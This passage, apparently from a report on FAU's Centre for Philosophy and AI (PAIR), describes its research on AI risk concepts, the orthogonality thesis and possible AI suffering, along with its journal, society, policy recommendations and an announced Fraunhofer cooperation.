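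Some of the work concerns the risks of advanced AI. The doctoral researcher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum examines concepts that arguments about AI risk often take for granted, including goals, agency, planning and manipulation. Müller had already written on the subject in a 2022 paper with M. Cannon about existential risk and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have any goal.

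Related research concerns whether AI systems could be harmed. While at PAIR, Dung published *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, on the possibility that humans may soon create systems that suffer, in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*. According to PAIR's *News*, Dung also won the €10,000 Barbara Wengeler Prize for work on AI and animal consciousness. Gorr's doctoral project is based on the view that an AI system would deserve moral concern only if it had interests of a certain kind, which comparisons with animals might help to identify.

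The centre also edits *Philosophy of AI*, a journal that charges neither authors nor readers. The fellows it recruited in May 2024 were to spend a tenth of their time supporting the centre's journals and other activities. The centre organises the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, which Müller chairs. The society held its conference in Erlangen on 15 and 16 December 2023. PAIR's *Events* lists several smaller meetings since, including a workshop on AI and human dignity that PAIR ran with the National Autonomous University of Mexico in autumn 2024.

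FAU had also promised links with public administration, but there is less to show for this. The clearest example is a set of seven recommendations on AI that the Humboldt professors in the field sent to the German government in October 2023. They had agreed on them unanimously at a meeting in Aachen, and Müller was one of the initiators. However, the recommendations came from a group of award winners and were only partly PAIR's work.

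### The Fraunhofer plan

When Müller was selected, FAU announced a cooperation on trustworthy AI with the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, but neither PAIR nor the institute seems to have publicised a joint project. PAIR's grant list, events page and news page do not mention one. The two may have informal contacts, or an unfunded collaboration that would not appear in the grant list. Researchers from the institute's ADA Lovelace Center do work with FAU on AI, but through the university's Research Center for Mathematics of Data.
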